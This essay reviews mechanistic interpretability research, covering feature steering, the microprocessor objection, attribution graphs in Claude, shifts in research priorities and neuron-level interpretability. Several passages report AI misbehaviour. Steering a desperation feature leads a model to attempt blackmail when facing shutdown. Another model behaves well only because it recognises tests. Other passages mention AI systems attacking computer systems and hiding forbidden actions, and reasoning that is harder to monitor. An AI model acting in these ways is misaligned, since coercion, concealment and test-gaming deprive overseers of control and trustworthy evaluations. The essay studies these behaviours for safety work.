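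The 93% alone would not confirm the explanation, because steering might have restored the answers artificially. The narrower intervention is better evidence because it acted at the place identified in the explanation and shifted attention back towards the correct answers. Still, the explanation is incomplete. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct answer should also have helped, but it did not consistently. Increasing that feature on the wrong answer restored accuracy only to 81%. Some of the interaction also involved parts of the activations that the team's features did not capture. Anthropic published the work as preliminary, and it concerns one narrow behaviour.

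Choosing the right feature to steer is often harder. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a model that was asked for the colour of grass. Two features were active on the word "green" and seemed to favour the same output words. Suppressing the first changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the second did not change it. The second feature fed into features for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it when the model was asked for the hex value of green changed the answer to the code for blue.

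The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the candidates, and scored the position of the right one from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random ranking would average 0.5. With only the passages that most activated each feature, the score was 0.457. Adding the output words each feature favoured lowered it to 0.446, and adding the later features each one connected to lowered it to 0.355. Because the team had chosen groups that were hard to tell apart, little can be concluded from these scores about features in general. But they do show that knowing what activates a feature can be little better than guessing when trying to identify what it does.

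The connections in this test came from the weights, adjusted for how often the features are active together. Reading weights can therefore help researchers decide which experiments to run. In another test, several features related to desperation looked alike, but only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Increasing that feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail in a fictional scenario where it faced a shutdown. None of the other features had this effect.

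### The microprocessor objection

Four years before Olah's note, Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, gave a reason to doubt that access leads to understanding. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. They had its complete wiring diagram, knew how each transistor worked, and could record or change anything in the simulation. Engineers fully understand the chip, so they could compare their results with the correct answer.

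The lesion experiment forced each of the chip's 3,510 transistors on, one at a time, and tested whether the system could still draw the first frame of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference, while 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped just one. (The published counts add up to one too many.) A researcher might wrongly conclude that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors. This would be a mistake because the chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that different games happen to need at different moments.

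Other methods did no better. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the examples shown had a direct role in setting it. A statistical summary of all the activity picked out the chip's clock and its read-write signal, but finding them did not explain how the processor works. Jonas and Kording concluded that these methods would not be enough even with unlimited data.

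*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) argues against people who think interpretability is impossible. It says neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. This is a fair reason for optimism, but it doesn't answer Jonas and Kording, because the same is true of the microprocessor. People also designed the processor's circuits, which they didn't do for a neural network's weights.

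A better reply is that circuits research goes beyond recordings and lesions by reading mechanisms from the weights and testing them. Jonas and Kording suggested that lesions would be more informative if researchers could isolate a single computation, and that anyone who knew processors contain adders could have searched for one. Researchers studying curve detectors had a specific algorithm to test. Jonas and Kording also mention replacing a part with a synthetic one as a possible standard of understanding, and the hand-made curve circuit came reasonably close to meeting it.

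The team also used the 129 questions to isolate a computation. They compared the same question with and without a harmful purpose, and traced the effect to particular interactions between features. The reply is weaker here because no one has rebuilt that mechanism and some of it remains unexplained. For most of what a large language model does, researchers have no specific algorithm to look for, and superposition makes it hard to find one in the weights. Without a known algorithm, an ablation in a language model can mislead in the same way as a lesion in the chip.

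Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on systems whose workings people already know, and interpretability researchers now do this too. Sharkey and colleagues describe small networks made by translating a simple program into weights, so that the right explanation is known in advance. One group tested an automatic circuit-finding tool on such a network. These tests can expose a bad method, but passing them is weaker evidence that a method will work on a large trained model, whose mechanisms may look nothing like a program that a person would write.

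## Anthropic's research programme and the shared model

Olah posted his note just as Anthropic was getting started, but the reasons Anthropic's researchers gave at the time for their interpretability work differ from the note's. In a 2021 paper on transformer circuits, which testingthewaters (2026) quotes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, Elhage and colleagues pointed out that people keep discovering unexpected and sometimes harmful capabilities in language models years after training. They hoped to explain such problems, and perhaps anticipate them, by reverse engineering models the way a programmer reverse engineers a compiled program. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, also traces many of the risks of AI to people's inability to see how models work. Olah's involvement in the programme and its dependence on the access he described don't show that the note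 was its source.

### From weights to attribution graphs

The 2021 work used access to the weights. In a transformer that has attention but no ordinary neurons, researchers can describe every operation in terms of the tokens that go in and come out, so they never have to work out what the numbers in between mean. This method doesn't work for most language models, because they do have ordinary neurons.

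Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, developed the comparison with software. A network's parameters correspond to a program's machine code and its activations to the contents of memory. Nobody could understand a network or an operating system by checking every possible input, but programmers do eventually understand operating systems, because the code is a finite description of what happens on all inputs. However, a line such as y = x + 5 means nothing to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for, so Olah concluded that finding a network's variables is arguably the central task.

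The essay does not mention brains. It keeps the note's confidence in the weights but adds that researchers have to understand the neurons first, as the curve detectors had illustrated. The comparison with programs is a little generous to networks. As Olah says, programs have tidy memory partly because programmers find tidy layouts easier to think about, but no programmer laid out a network's activations. He thought a neuron's cut-off at zero might have a similar effect by making single neurons a natural place to keep a feature, but he accepted that many neurons don't work this way.

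Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to try to find the variables. This work relied mainly on unlimited, noiseless recording, because an autoencoder learns its features from activations on a huge amount of text. The 2023 study used a small one-layer model, and in 2024 the team studied Claude, Anthropic's own language model. Researchers also made a version called "Golden Gate Claude", which the public could talk to for a short time. They had turned up the activity related to the Golden Gate Bridge so far that the model brought every conversation back to it. This demonstration relied on how easily researchers can intervene in a neural network, which is another advantage Olah describes.

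In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method combines recording, weights and intervention. They first trained a replacement for the model's neurons, made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For each prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns fixed and added "error nodes" to stand for whatever the replacement got wrong. They could then calculate how strongly each feature pushed later features and the answer up or down. Removing the minor contributions left an attribution graph, a map of the steps from one prompt to one answer.

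For example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas excited features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour Austin, and a more direct shortcut also contributed. To check this in the original model, the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". In another case, the model seemed to choose the rhyme "rabbit" before starting the line that ends with it. Steering the model away from "rabbit" worked only at the line break, where the plan was active. The team found planned words in about half the poems it examined.

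Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes, and say that even those cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The quarter is therefore a rough success rate, by the researchers' own judgement, and is weak evidence of how much of the model they understood. Some of their checks are also weaker than they look, because the interventions hold activations in the earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees that the direct effects there match the graph. The team therefore puts most weight on changes in the model's answer.

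Here Lindsey and colleagues explicitly compare their maps to wiring diagrams of the brain. They also compare features to cells, but warn against taking that too literally. They use these analogies to explain the method, not to argue that networks are easier to understand than brains. Anthropic's information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* even illustrates how little anyone understands about language models by comparing them to the brain, which neuroscientists are nowhere near working out.

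### Two teams change course

In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it no longer aimed to reverse engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that progress toward that goal, including their own, had disappointed them. Autoencoders still reconstructed activations with significant, persistent errors. Self-repair, the compensation that McGrath and colleagues had measured, kept researchers from getting clean results from interventions. Models had also begun to use long chains of reasoning and outside tools, which makes the algorithm researchers have to explain much more complicated.

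Their main example of a better approach came from Lindsey's team at Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Lindsey's team computed a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, and the team understood only very incompletely what was happening inside the model.

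Nanda and colleagues now judge their research by proxy tasks, which are practical tests with a clear result, such as finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. They regret spending much of 2024 making autoencoders more accurate and sparser without knowing whether this made the autoencoders more useful. They had expected classifiers built from a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. They still value autoencoders for revealing things nobody thought to look for, and they don't want all ambitious work to stop. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, said more bluntly that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had is "probably dead".

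A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year it had turned towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also started to describe model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

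One of Lindsey's reasons is that AI systems have seriously misbehaved, for example by attacking real people's computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may stop being a good way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help predict how training will affect the alignment of future models.

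These reasons are consistent with Olah's comparison. Monitoring a model's activations depends on being able to record them all. An investigator can also rerun a model on the exact input that preceded an incident, which nobody can do with a human suspect. The team has moved away from the hope of accounting for a whole model piece by piece.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present one of Anthropic's newer tools in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description, rewarding both for accurate reconstruction. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped them find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

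The reward does not directly require a description to be true. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the describing model can make up thoughts, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which part of the description. It also warns that if researchers must always compete with simple methods on practical tasks, the work that survives will be whatever performs best, whether or not it produces any understanding. The problem of invented thoughts is most serious for automatic monitoring. It matters less in an audit like that of Opus 4.6, where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with independent methods.

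Lindsey's interest in several levels of abstraction has a precedent in neuroscience. The vision scientist David Marr argued around 1980 that understanding a system means knowing what problem it solves, what steps it takes and how its physical parts carry them out. Studying the parts alone won't reveal what problem the system solves. In 2024 Zhonghao He and colleagues argued for analysing artificial networks this way. In the Dallas example, the problem is to name a capital, the steps lead from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and the parts are neurons and weights.

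The Circuits researchers began with the parts of a network and hoped to work upwards. Some recent studies by Anthropic's team start at a higher level, including two that Anthropic lists among its main results. One describes a mental workspace in Claude that holds thoughts missing from its output, and the other examines what emotion concepts do in the model. This looks like Marr's scheme, but the resemblance may be a coincidence, since Lindsey's stated reasons concern safety.

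### Back to the neurons

Nick Cammarata, who led much of the work on curve detectors, has become more optimistic about the ambitious version. He has returned to studying neurons directly, now at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that he and others misread the evidence for superposition.

Cammarata's argument starts with the car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to be spread over several dog neurons. He and Olah found that circuit in 2019, and *Zoom In* used it to introduce the idea. If the network were storing the car feature there, later neurons should read it from that combination of neurons, but Cammarata says none do. He never saw another example, and as far as he knows nobody has published one.

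He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. He found 99–100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one has separate neurons for different kinds.

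Cammarata estimates that about 90% of what he calls neuron poles in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. He thinks most neurons that look mixed have branched out from an earlier job during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

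These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included, as Cammarata says. Weak activations were also the problematic part of the curve detectors' behaviour. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and *David Africa's Shortform* (2026) calls its most optimistic version highly speculative. Legible neurons also wouldn't remove all interference, since Turner and colleagues found some directly between tokens.

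Still, there is support from outside Goodfire. In a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also found neurons in open models easier to interpret than earlier research had assumed (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The neurons they picked to detect harmful text generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons are therefore useful even if Cammarata turns out to be wrong about superposition.

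Cammarata's work continues the original approach quite closely. He studies neurons and how they connect, and tests his explanations by experiment, though now on a scale that only AI agents make possible. He calls this "rapid normal science", after "normal science", Kuhn's term for research in a field that has a paradigm. In 2020 he and Olah wrote that interpretability did not have a paradigm.

### One model for everyone

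The shared model is the advantage in Olah's note that has carried over least well to Claude. Anyone could download InceptionV1 and look up the car detector, neuron 447 in layer 4c. Claude's weights are secret, so people outside Anthropic can't examine a neuron that Anthropic's researchers describe. Those researchers do share a model, but the company keeps replacing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report results for three versions of Claude, and each version needed its own pair of trained describers.

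Autoencoders and replacement models make sharing harder still. Neuron 447 is part of InceptionV1 itself, whereas a feature in the Dallas graph belongs to the 30-million-feature replacement model that Lindsey's team trained. Two people discussing that feature need the same replacement model as well as the same Claude model. If Cammarata is right that neurons are good units, colleagues could go back to identifying a unit by its layer and number.

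Open models restore much of what researchers had with InceptionV1, since everyone can record from, ablate and edit an identical copy. Anthropic's researchers now release tools for open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published trained describers for popular ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released an improved lens, a tool for reading out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers, with an online demonstration on an open Qwen model. But it is uncertain whether findings from open models also hold for closed ones. As testingthewaters writes of Goodfire's results, nobody outside the companies knows whether the techniques work on models with secret architectures, though it is reasonable to expect that some will.

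The argument then depends on universality, for which *Zoom In* had only anecdotes. The evidence since then is mixed. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point, and found that just 1–5% of neurons had close counterparts in the others. That may understate the similarity, because a feature could have its own neuron in one model and be spread over several in another. Cammarata reports similar proportions of legible neurons in models as different as Qwen3-32B and Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters. This is a weaker kind of universality, because two models can have similar proportions of legible neurons without having the same ones. Researchers can reuse their methods on a new model, but so far they can't rely on finding the same neurons there.

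The most surprising evidence for universality comes from mice. InceptionV1 contains high-low frequency detectors, which detect boundaries between fine texture and blur. In 2023 Zhiwei Ding and colleagues described neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice that respond to a texture in one part of their field of view, regardless of its position, and to a fixed pattern in the other. The line between the two parts tended to match object boundaries where the fineness of detail changes.

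Ding and colleagues found these preferences by generating images with an artificial model of the mouse neurons, an approach Olah had doubted because the images might excite only the model. To address this, they showed the images to mice and confirmed that the real neurons responded strongly. The mouse neurons at least closely resemble the ones in InceptionV1, but similar responses don't establish that similar circuits produce them.

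### The keynote and the ethical bonus

In 2026 Olah presented his comparison to computational neuroscientists in a video keynote at Cosyne, a conference in Lisbon with 1,366 attendees. He asked the organizers not to post the talk online, so the main record is *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, one attendee's account from notes and memory. Olah appealed to the audience to help him understand language models. He argued that brains and language models both have neurons and that the models are easier to study, so if researchers can't figure out the models, they probably can't figure out the brain either.

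The attendee agreed with the comparison but thought it missed the point of the conference, since many of the researchers who have stayed in neuroscience specifically want to understand animals and brains. The talk seems to have been poorly received, and an openly hostile question drew applause. Olah's conclusion about the brain is also less secure than his premise. A brain circuit with sparse wiring and a known purpose, such as the fly's visual system, could be easier to understand than a large language model, even though researchers have much better access to the model.

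Olah began the keynote with a list of worries, including the possibility that AI deserves moral consideration. He had raised the same possibility in 2021, when he qualified his point that research on artificial networks has the bonus of sparing animals. Anthropic's work on emotion concepts has made the question more concrete without answering it. The researchers found representations of emotions that influence what Claude does, but no evidence of an emotional state that persists in its activity, and they stress that their findings don't imply any subjective experience. The attendee concludes from this that the model has no feelings of its own, which goes further than the researchers do. If models did have feelings, turning up a model's desperation to see whether it resorts to blackmail would require the kind of judgement that Olah was glad not to have to make about animals.
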